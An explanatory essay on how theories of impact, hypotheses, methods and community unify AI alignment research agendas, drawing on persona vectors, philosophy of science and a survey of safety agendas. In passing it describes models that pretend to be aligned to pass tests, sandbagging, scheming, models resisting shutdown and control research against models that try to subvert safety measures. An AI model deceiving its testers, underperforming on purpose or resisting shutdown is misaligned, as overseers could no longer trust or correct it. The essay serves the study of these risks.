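# Theories of impact as the unifying element of alignment research agendas

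## What is a theory of impact, and what else can hold a research agenda together?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Many enter the field because they fear that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Their work falls into research agendas, bodies of work by several people or groups that the field treats as one line of research. Researchers often justify an agenda with a theory of impact, an account of the steps by which the research would reduce catastrophic risk. Philosophers of science, however, have usually pointed to shared hypotheses, concepts and model solutions to explain what makes many people's work one line of research.

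A single project can show the difference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a technique for reading and adjusting a language model's character traits. An automated procedure takes a plain-language description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and extracts a direction v in the model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. To monitor the trait, a developer can take the activations h at the last token (roughly, the last word) of a prompt, before the model answers, and project them onto v. The trait tends to show more strongly in the answer when the projection is larger. The developer can also adjust the trait by adding αv to the activations while the model runs. A negative α weakens the trait, which could undo a character change that later training introduced by accident.

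The project's main assumption about neural networks is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states as the idea that networks often encode meaningful variables as directions, or as subspaces of a few dimensions. Word2vec, an older method for representing words as vectors, had already given the idea some support, since simple arithmetic on its vectors produced predictable changes of meaning. But the hypothesis does little to explain how the project would make a catastrophe less likely. That explanation has to include who would use the monitor, what they would do differently because of it, and why the difference would matter. Researchers who agree entirely about directions in the residual stream may therefore still have no shared view of who would use them.

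Persona vectors belong to mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the numbers the network computes for a given input). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so the finished network contains mechanisms that nobody designed. Interpretability researchers search it for features, internal signals that stand for something recognisable such as a negation or an open bracket, and for circuits, connected components that together perform part of the computation. They can test an explanation by intervening on a component and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Geoffrey Hinton was already finding interpretable units in small networks in 1986, and language and vision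 researchers pursued similar questions separately for years before their work converged under the present name. Many interpretability researchers are now motivated by safety. Tests of behaviour alone can miss a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and they hope to detect such a model by examining its internals. Barez and colleagues consider it unsettled whether present methods are good enough for that.

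### From a research result to lower risk

The idea of a theory of impact has a forerunner in the evaluation of social programmes. Evaluators of American initiatives against urban poverty had mostly measured outcomes such as school attendance and unemployment. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss proposed that they instead identify the "theories of change" behind a programme, lay out every assumption, and find out which ones fail. As an example, she breaks the theory behind a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people into fifteen "micro-steps", which start with training in accessible places and end with a steady job. Along the way, the young people must hear of the programme, sign up, attend, learn, and look for work. Trainers can influence some of the steps, but others depend on employers, who must have jobs to fill and be willing to hire the trainees.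 Because so many steps could fail, Weiss was not surprised that even the best such programmes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent.

Alignment researchers adopted both the idea and its vocabulary, and Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) uses "theory of impact" and "theory of change" interchangeably. In alignment research, the chain starts with a research output. Someone uses the output, that use changes a decision or a system, and the change lowers risk. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence, in which insights about a model lead to actions, and the actions ideally lead to improvements, for instance in safety. The paper defines actions as human decisions that nobody would have taken without the insight and that serve some goal outside interpretability.

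Written out for persona vectors, with a readiness to deceive users as the trait, a theory of impact might look like this:

1. The projection onto the vector tracks the trait even in situations unlike those from which researchers extracted it (an empirical claim).
2. Developers of the most capable models will run the monitor, and will retrain or hold back a model that scores badly (a claim about institutions).
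3. They would not have caught or cured the problem by other means (partly an empirical claim about rival methods, partly a claim about what developers would otherwise do).
4. Some of the models that they correct would have contributed to a catastrophe (an empirical claim, though one that nobody can test directly).
5. The reduction in risk is worth the research effort and the cost of false alarms (a value judgement).

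Experiments on networks bear mainly on the claim that the monitor tracks the trait, and even here, success at reading a variable does not guarantee success at controlling behaviour with it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) separates the two. A linear probe may recover a variable from the activations even though that variable has no causal influence on what the model does. A theory of impact that relies on monitoring therefore needs different evidence from one that relies on steering. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, the effects of steering depend heavily on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the architecture, and steering may suppress a symptom while the computation behind it continues. This suppression would be worrying for safety uses, because a model that merely looks less deceptive would pass the check.

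Experiments on a network cannot establish what developers will do. Orgad and colleagues observe that most interpretability methods require access to weights and activations, which the developers of the most powerful models often keep private. Only a few firms, and the outsiders they admit, can therefore act on a persona vector. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests a more formal route from use to decision, in which sufficiently thorough interpretability could help developers construct safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. But a safety case changes a decision only where somebody demands one and can refuse a bad one. A regulator with that power plays the same role in this chain as a willing employer does in Weiss's.

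A theory of impact can easily omit the comparison with other means. Orgad and colleagues include this comparison in their definition of an action, and they cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. If a developer could have removed the deceptive trait with a better prompt, the persona vector has had no impact, however well it works. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023), an exercise from a workshop for alignment researchers, lists this comparison first among three questions to settle about any proposed use: whether it needs the model's internals at all, how much human understanding it needs, and how complete the explanation has to be.

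The value judgement is easier to miss than the other claims because alignment researchers so often agree on it. Evidence can help estimate how much a monitor lowers the chance of catastrophe, but it cannot determine how long a delay to a useful medical model would be justified by that reduction, or how to weigh an unlikely extinction against harms that people already suffer. Someone who gives more weight to present harms could accept every empirical and institutional claim in the list and still prefer to fund something else.

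### Niiniluoto's technical norm

Weiss remarked that in a sense all policy is theory, since a policy amounts to the claim that a certain course of action will bring about the desired outcome. The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto made a related point about applied science in 1993. He held that design sciences produce knowledge as technical norms, a term he took from Georg Henrik von Wright. A technical norm states what someone ought to do, given what they want and their situation. Von Wright's stock example is that if you want to make a cold hut habitable, you must heat it.

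Can a sentence with "ought" in it be true or false? Von Wright confessed that the matter was not clear to him. Niiniluoto thought that it could, as Zwart, Franssen and Kroes (2018), in *Practical Inference*, recount: the norm about the hut is true if and only if heating the hut really is necessary for making it habitable. Zwart and colleagues show what it takes for the corresponding argument to be valid. In its simplest version, with O for "it ought to be that" and □ for empirical necessity, it runs:

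O(habitable)
□(habitable → heated)
therefore O(heated)

The argument is valid if one adds the principle that whatever is necessary for something obligatory is itself obligatory (□(P → Q) → (OP → OQ)). Zwart and colleagues consider this version too crude because it doesn't represent change or action, so they move to a logic of actions. There, the argument is that if every path from the present state of the world to a habitable hut includes heating the hut, anyone obliged to make the hut habitable is obliged to heat it.

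A theory of impact fits the form. Let A be a lower risk of catastrophe, B a situation in which advanced models may behave well under test and badly afterwards, and X the study of their internals. Read as a claim of necessity the norm is almost certainly false, since there might be other ways to make such models safe, or to avoid building them. Niiniluoto also allowed weaker norms, in which the means is sufficient for the end or only makes it probable. Alignment researchers usually need something weaker still:

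P(catastrophe | X, B) < P(catastrophe | not X, B)

This inequality and the assumption that the world is in situation B are both hypotheses, true or false regardless of what anyone wants. A theory of impact is largely made of hypotheses, so proposing that theories of impact unite an agenda *instead of* hypotheses makes a false distinction. Unlike the linear representation hypothesis, which is about networks, the hypotheses in a theory of impact are mostly about what would follow if people understood networks better, although a few are about networks too, as the case of persona vectors shows.

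The form also distinguishes a theory of impact from a purpose alone. A is the only part that states what the researchers want, and people who want the same A can disagree about B and X. Weiss imagines a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection, working under a supervisor who requires children to master numbers and colours before they receive approval. Both presumably want the children to do well, but their tacit theories of how to achieve that differ so much that, in Weiss's judgement, their efforts tend to cancel out.

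### Purpose, hypotheses, methods and community

At least four things could unify a research agenda. The first is purpose, where researchers pursue the same end, whatever they believe about the object they study. This unity of purpose comes in degrees, from merely sharing an end to agreeing on a theory of impact. The second is a set of hypotheses. Researchers who share core hypotheses and concepts about their object have theoretical unity, even if they work for quite different ends, as when an academic linguist and a safety team both assume that networks store meanings as directions. The third is methods. Researchers may gather around a technique, such as probing or steering, because they know how to use it and it keeps yielding results. The fourth is a community whose members train one another, review one another's papers, attend the same workshops and apply to the same funders.

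Three philosophers have supplied most of the vocabulary for this question, and each works with a unit larger and longer-lived than a single theory. Thomas Kuhn (1962) called his unit a paradigm, a word he used in more than twenty senses by the count of one sympathetic reader, Margaret Masterman. In a later postscript he reduced these to two, which Hassan and Mingers (2018) quote and discuss in *Reinterpreting the Kuhnian paradigm in information systems*. In the broad sense, a paradigm is all the beliefs, values and techniques that a scientific community shares. In the narrow sense, it is one part of these, the concrete solved problems on which scientists model their solutions to new ones. Kuhn later preferred the term "disciplinary matrix" for the broad sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, the matrix comprises basic laws, beliefs about what exists,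 values for judging research, and exemplary problems. Kuhn wrote that a student who learns a paradigm acquires "theory, methods, and standards together, usually in an inextricable mixture". On this view, hypotheses, methods and community are not really rival ways of unifying research, because a mature science passes them on together.

Imre Lakatos wanted a more precisely defined unit. His research programme is a sequence of theories with a common hard core, a few central theses that scientists in the programme decline to give up. The hard core of Newtonian astronomy is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. These entail nothing about tonight's sky without auxiliary hypotheses about the positions and masses of the planets. Lakatos called the auxiliary hypotheses the protective belt because they shield the core from refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*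 explains the logic: if core and belt together entail an observation that fails to occur, they cannot both be right, but logic leaves open which to blame. A programme's negative heuristic is the rule that one blames the belt. Its positive heuristic is a rough plan for repairing the belt, such as looking for an unseen body when a planet strays from its predicted path. A researcher whose persona vector predicted nothing would be following this approach if she tried another layer and other prompts before she doubted that traits are directions. Lakatos did not think scientists should protect a core indefinitely, and he counted a programme as progressive only while its revisions predict new facts and some of the predictions come true.

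In a 1977 book, Larry Laudan replaced the programme with the research tradition, a set of general assumptions about what kinds of things and processes a domain contains and how to study them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* notes that this resembles a paradigm without the emphasis on training and exemplars. A tradition is also less rigid than a programme, because Laudan allowed even its most basic assumptions to change. He saw no reason to say that Aristotelians left their tradition when they gave up the doctrine that motion in a void is impossible, or that Newtonians left theirs when they gave up the requirement that all matter have inertial mass.

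Practical purpose has little place in these accounts. In *Scientific Change* (1986), Laudan and colleagues restated the rival accounts' claims in a common vocabulary so that historians could test them. The aims they list among scientists' shared assumptions are cognitive. They attribute to Kuhn the thesis that scientists judge a set of such assumptions by factors other than its practical applications, and to both Kuhn and Laudan the thesis that the appraisal of a theory does not depend on whether it solves socially pressing problems. The accounts may have a gap here, because English-speaking philosophers of the period almost always took physics as their model of a science. That is at least as likely as the alternative, that people united by a practical aim do not form a scientific tradition.

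### Two tests

Two tests help to compare the candidates. In the removal test, one takes away a candidate element and considers whether the agenda would survive as recognisably the same line of research. By definition, a programme cannot survive losing its Lakatosian hard core. But the test is easy to apply too quickly. In Laudan's examples, the Aristotelians and the Newtonians outlived the loss of tenets that must once have looked indispensable. It also matters whether an element disappears or is replaced by another of the same kind. An agenda might need *some* theory of impact to attract money and recruits without needing any particular one, just as a laboratory might replace one technique with a better one and carry on.

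An element passes the guidance test if researchers could work out from it what to do next and what would count as success. Kuhn's exemplars pass because a scientist can imitate a solved problem without an explicit rule. The positive heuristic of a research programme also passes, since it exists to provide this guidance. For persona vectors, the bare aim of reducing catastrophic risk gives almost no guidance, since it does not even favour interpretability over lobbying. The linear representation hypothesis gives a good deal, because researchers can work out from it that they should look for a direction, check that the projection onto it predicts behaviour, intervene, and repeat at other layers.

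A detailed theory of impact gives a different kind of guidance. The claims listed above direct researchers to unfamiliar situations and to comparisons with prompting, and they affect how good the result has to be, but they don't indicate where in the network to look. *Impact stories for model internals* gives the example of testing whether a model has a dangerous capability. A crude method is good enough if it finds one. If it finds nothing, researchers who want to declare the model safe must show that their search was extremely thorough, or at least rigorous enough to put a useful bound on the danger. The same technique, applied to the same network, could therefore be sufficient under one theory of impact and far from sufficient under another.

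A candidate can do well on one test and badly on the other. Community, for example, does well on the removal test, because hardly any agenda would survive if everyone working on it left. But it does badly on the other, because a newcomer who knew only who her colleagues were would not know which experiment to run.

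## Is a shared aim what defines AI safety and its agendas?

Purpose is most plausible as a unifying element for AI safety as a whole. The field includes philosophers who ask whether any capable agent would have reasons to seek power, and engineers who build detectors for inputs unlike any in a model's training data. These researchers share few methods and hardly any hypotheses about neural networks. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that these researchers still belong to one field because they share an aim. On their "Safety Conception", a research project is part of AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

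### What belongs to AI safety?

Many safety researchers would probably agree with this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini doubt that these researchers apply it. They distinguish a manifest concept, which people take themselves to be using, from an operative concept, which determines how they actually classify cases. One of their examples is Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which first describes the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy also aims to reduce harm from AI, yet safety researchers often treat it as marginal or as part of another field.

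Harding and Kirk-Giannini find two trends that conflict with their own definition, the Safety Conception, which defines the field by a broader aim. Some researchers define it by a narrower aim, preventing catastrophic harm from future systems, which the paper calls the Catastrophic Conception. Others regard AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to manage them. This Engineering Conception must define the field by method, because if AI safety shared only an aim with safety engineering, it would be the same as the Safety Conception. A project therefore counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI.

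Current usage does not settle which conception is right, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept it would be best to have. They want it to explain why the central research programmes of AI safety belong to one field, and to help reduce the harms that AI causes. The Engineering Conception explains this poorly because it excludes philosophical arguments about power-seeking and governance proposals such as licences for models trained with a great deal of computing power. The Catastrophic Conception also does badly, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and research on interpretability or on resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail has no special connection to catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because they learned from text containing both, and assigning the two problems to different fields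 would obscure this shared cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini infer that any narrower concept would lose such connections, and that any broader one would admit projects with nothing to unify them.

But the example of hate speech and bombs gives little support to the view that a shared aim defines AI safety. The two are connected through training data, and someone could study that connection without wanting to reduce any harm. The connection is a good reason to investigate the two problems together, but it rests on a hypothesis about how models work. The shared aim explains why both outputs are worth preventing, but not whether one remedy would work on both.

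To apply the practical criterion, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much they can be expected to reduce harm from AI, and chooses the experts who advise governments on the same basis. The second focuses on catastrophes and ignores present and lesser harms, and the third focuses on engineering and ignores everything else. They predict that either restriction would make a community worse at reducing harm. They also argue that, because researchers can experiment only on existing systems, the catastrophe-focused community would count an experiment as AI safety only if the researchers added the premise that its results will carry over to future systems. If two papers reported similar experiments, only the one that included this premise would qualify. Researchers who include it tend to be those who already accept the Catastrophic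 Conception, so the requirement excludes other people.

A milder version of this problem affects the Safety Conception too. A linguist and a safety team might run the same experiment on a network's activations, but only the safety team would aim to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a piece of work to belong to several disciplines, but whether it belongs to AI safety still depends on the researchers' aim, not just its content.

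Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer two objections to their broad definition. The first is that it is trivial. They reply that it excludes much ethical and political work on AI, such as research on whether those who exercise power through AI do so legitimately, what justice requires for people whom a system has harmed, and how AI could help people to flourish. The second objection is that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They reply that catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority. The broad community would still favour work on it if that work reduced harm more effectively than other work, though they suspect that it is not more effective.

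This reply assumes that the community can estimate how much harm each project would prevent. Such estimates are very uncertain for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a field might sensibly reserve some effort for risks it cannot measure well. Someone who thinks so can still accept the Safety Conception as a definition, because deciding whether a project belongs to the field is different from ranking it against other projects.

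### Membership and organisation

A shared aim may determine who belongs to a field even if its members have little work in common. A surgeon and an official who designs tobacco taxes may both want to reduce deaths from heart disease. That aim explains why the same charity might fund them, but it doesn't help the surgeon decide which operation to try next, and the surgeon may never need to read anything the official writes. An aim can organise research only if researchers can use it to choose problems, recognise which of their colleagues' results matter to them, and tell when a result is good enough.

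Harding and Kirk-Giannini hope that the aim of reducing harm will do some of this organising. They recommend that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, that researchers on toxic outputs follow work on mechanistic interpretability, and that researchers on AI deception draw on studies of misinformation. These recommendations are sensible if findings in one area help in the other. A common aim gives people a reason to look for such connections but no reason to expect them, because whether they exist is an empirical question. Interpretability, for example, will be useful against toxic outputs if those outputs have internal causes that researchers can find and alter.

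The recent history of the word "safety" suggests that a broad aim can even cause division. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the older field of safety science, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that in discussions of AI the word now also covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as a chatbot's effects on its users' mood. Relative to safety science, then, existential risk is a later addition. Fearnley and Habli see benefits in this change, including broader risk assessments and safety cases whose writers have to specify which harms they considered. They also connect it with growing disputes between factions. After the 2023 AI summit, for instance, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained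 that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun".

Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the expansion is progress overall. But the people in these disputes presumably all want AI to do less harm, and their disagreement casts doubt on the hope that the Safety Conception will bring researchers together. Labels also don't indicate researchers' aims very reliably. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* describes a researcher who claimed to do "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and says that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

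### How the Shallow Review sorts agendas

It is easier to examine whether an aim organises research by looking at single agendas. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of an annual survey, sorts the field's output into such agendas. It covers the year to November 2025 and has about 800 links and 70 agendas. The review defines AI safety as technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large, unintended bad effects, which is close to the Catastrophic Conception. Its stated scope excludes misuse, but it includes an agenda that tests whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

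The reviewers gathered more than 3,000 links from preprints, forums and researchers' publication lists. They had language models filter and roughly sort the links, then went through them by hand. They spent only about two hours on each entry and admit they are specialists in almost none of the work. Ten friends in the field reviewed the draft, and the team then asked fifty technical researchers to quickly check the parts closest to their expertise.

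On the project's website, *Methodology* lists three things that can make something an agenda: similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". These correspond to methods, purpose and community, but the list omits shared hypotheses. The reviewers also think agendas vary greatly in how far they behave like a single agent. They put Anthropic's "very coherent" work on circuits at one extreme and iterative alignment, which they call "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious", at the other.

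They also tried automated clustering and asked an AI to revise their categories from the bottom up to fit the papers, but the results "weren't very good". If the members of each agenda shared distinctive concepts, one might expect software to detect this in the wording of their papers, so the failure is evidence against theoretical unity. The evidence is slight because clustering can fail for technical reasons and the team was still considering more advanced techniques.

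Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the reviewers came to find methods more useful than purposes or personalities for sorting a year's papers. In 2024 the main division was between "control" and "understanding", which describes what the research is for. In 2025 they replaced it with "black-box" and "white-box", which describes whether researchers work with a model's behaviour or its internals. They also made the agendas less "charisma-based" and more dependent on the type of solution.

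The papers do not divide cleanly by method either. The black-box branch includes a form of steering that changes a model's internal representations, while activation engineering, which does much the same, is in the white-box branch. The persona vectors paper appears in both branches, under two theories of impact. As part of character training, it should help developers design and control their models' personas. As part of activation engineering, it tests interpretability theories or adds another layer to a bundle of partial defences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead arranges research by stage of work. It begins with risk assessment and continues with development, which it divides into specifying a system's purpose, building the system and verifying that it works as specified. A survey can therefore arrange the same research in several workable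 ways, so its headings are weak evidence about what unites the researchers under each of them.

### What the counts can show

The full list in the Arb Research review has 74 entries. Of these, 67 have their own theory of impact (the reviewers write "theory of change"), the six under iterative alignment share one, and only AI control has none. Nearly every agenda therefore has a stated theory of impact, but this may be mainly because the reviewers' template has a field for one.

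Many of the statements are thin. The theory for "Other interpretability" is to explore alternative conceptual frameworks and physics-inspired methods, "Or be 'pragmatic'". The theory for the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, is to "Fix formal epistemology to work out how to avoid deep training problems". Only a handful of the 74 entries mention the laboratories or regulators who would have to act on the results. The gap under control is misleading in the other direction, because few agendas have a clearer account of what their results are for. Control researchers assume that early transformative AI systems are misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures, and they look for ways to get useful work out of these systems while preventing sabotage.

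The reviewers also matched agendas with thirteen alignment problems from a 2023 list by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. The totals, in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), include 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for corrigibility, the willingness of a system to let people shut it down or modify it. The most common problem, with 29 agendas, is that goals learned in training may generalise badly to new situations. One problem, that a plan adequate to prevent catastrophe may be too complex for people to check, has no agenda at all. An agenda can have several labels, and a count of the review's entries by branch shows how widely four of them are spread:

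| Branch (number of agendas) | Specifying values | Goals that generalise badly | AI that fools its supervisors | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box (25) | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| White-box (14) | 5 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Safety by construction (3) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Make AI solve it (5) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Theory (9) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Multi-agent (6) | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluations (12) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
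| All (74) | 24 | 29 | 26 | 6 |

Agendas with the same aim sit in different branches. The 24 agendas that aim to specify values are spread over six of the seven branches. They include filtering harmful material out of training data, staging debates between AI systems for a human judge, and agent foundations, which tries to define agency and optimisation mathematically. People who work on these might share no method or concept.

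Corrigibility looks like an exception because all six agendas labeled with it are in theory or multi-agent work, though this concentration may come from the labeling. The evaluations branch includes experiments on whether language models resist shutdown, which sounds like the same problem, but the entry that describes them has no problem label. The website calls Dalrymple's problems "noncanonical" because each is central to only one particular view of the field.

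The labels are outsiders' judgements, the reviewers' "best guess" about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded, and agenda members may never have seen some of them. One reader, apparently from the company AE Studio, commented that the entry on the company's work listed three outputs under invented titles and a critique that did not seem to exist. The reader suspected that a language model had produced them. The reviewers have since corrected the list of outputs. These errors did not concern aims, but they show that an entry could be published with mistakes that any member of the agenda would have noticed. The counts are therefore decent evidence that researchers with similar apparent aims do very different work, but they do not reliably show what those researchers believe they have in common.

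The review ends with a first-hand account of this from Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations. Over a decade, Demski saw research partnerships begin with "a sense of a common project" and then drift apart, often because of "some deep disagreement in matters of taste". One spring the trend reversed, and conversations that had once seemed hypothetical started to affect Demski's own research. Demski and his colleagues had gained what he calls "a shared space" of ideas. This is only one person's recollection, but his colleagues had presumably wanted advanced AI to go well all along, so a shared aim was apparently compatible with both drifting apart and coming together.

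### Three agendas under the two tests

Three agendas from the review show how differently a theory of impact can relate to the work. For each, one can ask whether the agenda would survive losing a candidate element (the removal test) and whether researchers could use that element to work out what to do next (the guidance test).

**Iterative alignment** is the routine work of adjusting a model, examining its outputs and adjusting it again. Arb Research roughly estimates that more than 500 people work on it full-time, mostly at AI companies. Its stated theory of impact is a list of about a dozen assumptions, most of them empirical claims about AI. The list assumes that language models do not seem very dangerous, that progress is generally smooth, and that dangerous capabilities are harder to produce than alignment. It also assumes that training creates no "mesaoptimisers" (networks that pursue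 objectives of their own), that models cannot easily deceive without practice, and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. The list reads more like a critic's account of what would have to be true than a plan any company has adopted, because it keeps repeating the word "assume".

The list omits the institutional steps that made up much of the theory for persona vectors. Those steps matter little here because the companies that do this work also release the resulting models. Nearly everything on the list depends on how models behave, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, such as compliance with their developers' specifications, but the improvement is too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capability. Better scores fit the assumption of smooth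 progress, but they are weaker evidence about deception, since a model that successfully deceived its testers would also score well.

The assumptions give researchers almost no guidance. The website repeats them for techniques that have little to do with each other. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) describes requesting mild misbehaviour during training so that the model does not become more inclined to misbehave in general. The same review's *Inference-time* (2025) describes altering internal representations or token probabilities without changing the weights. Nobody could derive either procedure from the belief that progress is smooth. Researchers get their guidance from the method, which is to change something, measure the outputs and try again.

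The theory of impact also fails the removal test. An engineer who rejected every assumption on the list could no longer believe that iterative alignment is enough, but could keep the same job. Companies need models that follow instructions whether or not the same training would make a far more capable system safe.

**Evaluations** make up a whole branch. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists twelve agendas with 183 papers, some of which appear more than once. Fifty-seven of the papers are in red-teaming, where researchers attack models to find their weaknesses. Other evaluators test models' knowledge of virology, measure how long a task a model can complete alone, or check whether it can copy itself to another computer. They all supply information to somebody who has a decision to make, though they share no theory of how models work. The stated theory of impact for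 capability evaluations is that companies and regulators will be better informed about which security measures are already necessary, "and hopefully they extrapolate". As with a monitor for persona vectors, the benefit depends on whether those companies and regulators act on the information.

This purpose passes the removal test better than any hypothesis does. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do. Critics cited in the review think the models in sandbagging tests are merely playing along with contrived scenarios. If the critics are right, the sandbagging agenda is undermined, but people who test knowledge of virology can continue as before. If nobody wanted the information, though, there would be little reason to group a virology quiz and an attack on a model's safeguards in the same branch.

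The aim of supplying information also guides evaluators better than the aim of reducing harm, because it provides a standard of success. An evaluation is good if those who know the result can predict or decide better than they otherwise would. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the researchers on the review's list, reported that tests for the precursors of scheming (covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing aligned) had limited power to predict the results of later tests for scheming itself. By this standard the precursor tests were disappointing, whatever else they revealed about the models. But the aim of supplying information does not tell an evaluator which scenarios to construct. She also needs a hypothesis about how a model might cause harm, and often another about how it might behave differently when it recognises a test. Five of the twelve agendas have no problem label, which is unsurprising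 because measuring a capability solves none of Dalrymple's problems, though it may show which of them are urgent.

**Learning dynamics**, also known as developmental interpretability, comes closest to an agenda built on one hypothesis. Its researchers, several of them at the organisation Timaeus, hold that structures form inside a network during training and leave traces that people can detect and interpret. Much of the work uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning due to the statistician Sumio Watanabe. The theory concerns models in which many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks. For a region of possible parameter settings, its central quantity is the free energy F, approximately

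F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error of the best settings in the region, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the effective complexity of the solution there. Bayesian learning favours the region with the lowest F. Suppose a simple solution has an average error 0.01 higher than a complex one, but a learning coefficient lower by 2. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution pays 10 for its errors and saves about 14 on complexity, so it wins. With 10,000 examples it pays 100 and saves only about 18, and the complex solution takes over. The theory therefore predicts that a learner may prefer a simpler, less accurate solution for a while and then switch. Developers train networks by gradient descent and not by Bayesian inference, so the researchers need the further hypothesis that real training behaves in a similar way.

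This gives them plenty of guidance. They can estimate the learning coefficient at successive points in training, look for sudden changes, and check whether a new internal structure or ability appears at the same time. The hypothesis also does well on the removal test. Without it, the line of research associated with Timaeus would be hard to recognise. Researchers would still study how networks change during training, and some outputs in the review's entry are of this general kind.

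Its theory of impact is easier to replace. The entry in the review gives three uses for the work: automating interpretability, predicting when dangerous capabilities will emerge, and intervening early against deceptiveness or misaligned values. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, draws on the same mathematics but offers a different theory of impact. It argues that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the distribution of training data. The data shape a network's internal structure, which helps determine how the network behaves in new situations. The paper concludes that alignment requires a deep scientific understanding of this sequence. The review lists the paper under data quality (in the black-box branch) and data attribution (in the white-box branch), but not under learning dynamics.

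Their conclusion is a strong technical norm because it makes understanding necessary to achieve the aim, not merely helpful. Anyone who relies on iterative alignment has to reject it. If alignment is a superficial feature, developers can keep adjusting the data until the outputs are right, without knowing what happens inside the network. The two groups share an aim and, on this account, even use the same means to achieve it, but they disagree about how much a network's visible behaviour reveals about what it has learned.

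## What do the nineteen theories of impact for interpretability have in common?

Learning dynamics has one central hypothesis and a few interchangeable theories of impact, but mechanistic interpretability as a whole has many more such theories. Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* on 11 March 2022. He kept hearing different arguments for how the work would reduce existential risk, so he wrote down nineteen to think about them more clearly. Several came from an article by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger about the views of Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on circuits.

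Nanda wrote the list in one to three hours. He warned readers that he had not thought hard about the categories, that some overlapped substantially, and that he could probably have made the list much shorter. The list is therefore better evidence of what interpretability researchers were telling one another in 2022 than of how many separate ways their work could help.

Nanda also asked a small discussion group to rate each theory out of 10. He described the ratings as very off-the-cuff and told readers not to take them seriously. The table sorts the theories in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* by how they would reduce risk and shows where the group ranked each one.

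| Route to lower risk | Theories of impact (place in the ranking) |
|---|---|
| Speeding up alignment research | Force-multiplier on alignment research (1), better prediction of future systems (7), forecasting discontinuities (11) |
| Checking trained models | Auditing for deception (2), auditing (3), training AIs to interpret other AIs (9) |
| Shaping training | Informed oversight (5), intervening on training (6), improving human feedback (8), eliciting latent knowledge (10), interpretability tools in the loss function (13) |
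| Testing and publicising threat models | Empirical evidence for or against threat models (4) |
| Supporting norms and regulation | Norm setting (12), a culture that understands failures (14), a culture that notices its ignorance (16), enabling regulation (18), enabling coordination (19) |
| Extracting knowledge without deploying agents | Microscope AI (17) |
| None | Epistemic learned helplessness (15) |

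All five theories about norms and regulation are in the bottom eight. They depend most on people outside the field, and researchers may have less confidence in steps they cannot carry out themselves. The ranking cannot confirm this explanation, because a rating out of 10 does not separate how likely a theory is to work from how much good it would do.

### How much understanding each route needs

The top-rated theory, that interpretability would be a force-multiplier on alignment research, is among the least demanding. Suppose researchers try a new training method and the model still gives a misaligned answer. The answer shows that the method failed but not why. The researchers examine the model's internals and find that it was reacting to the wording of the question and ignoring the content, so they change the method and test it again. Examining the internals saves time if the clues it provides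 are right more often than guesses from behaviour alone. A wrong clue wastes an experiment, but the experiment will probably expose the mistake. The theory also assumes that the failures researchers can study today resemble the ones that will matter later.

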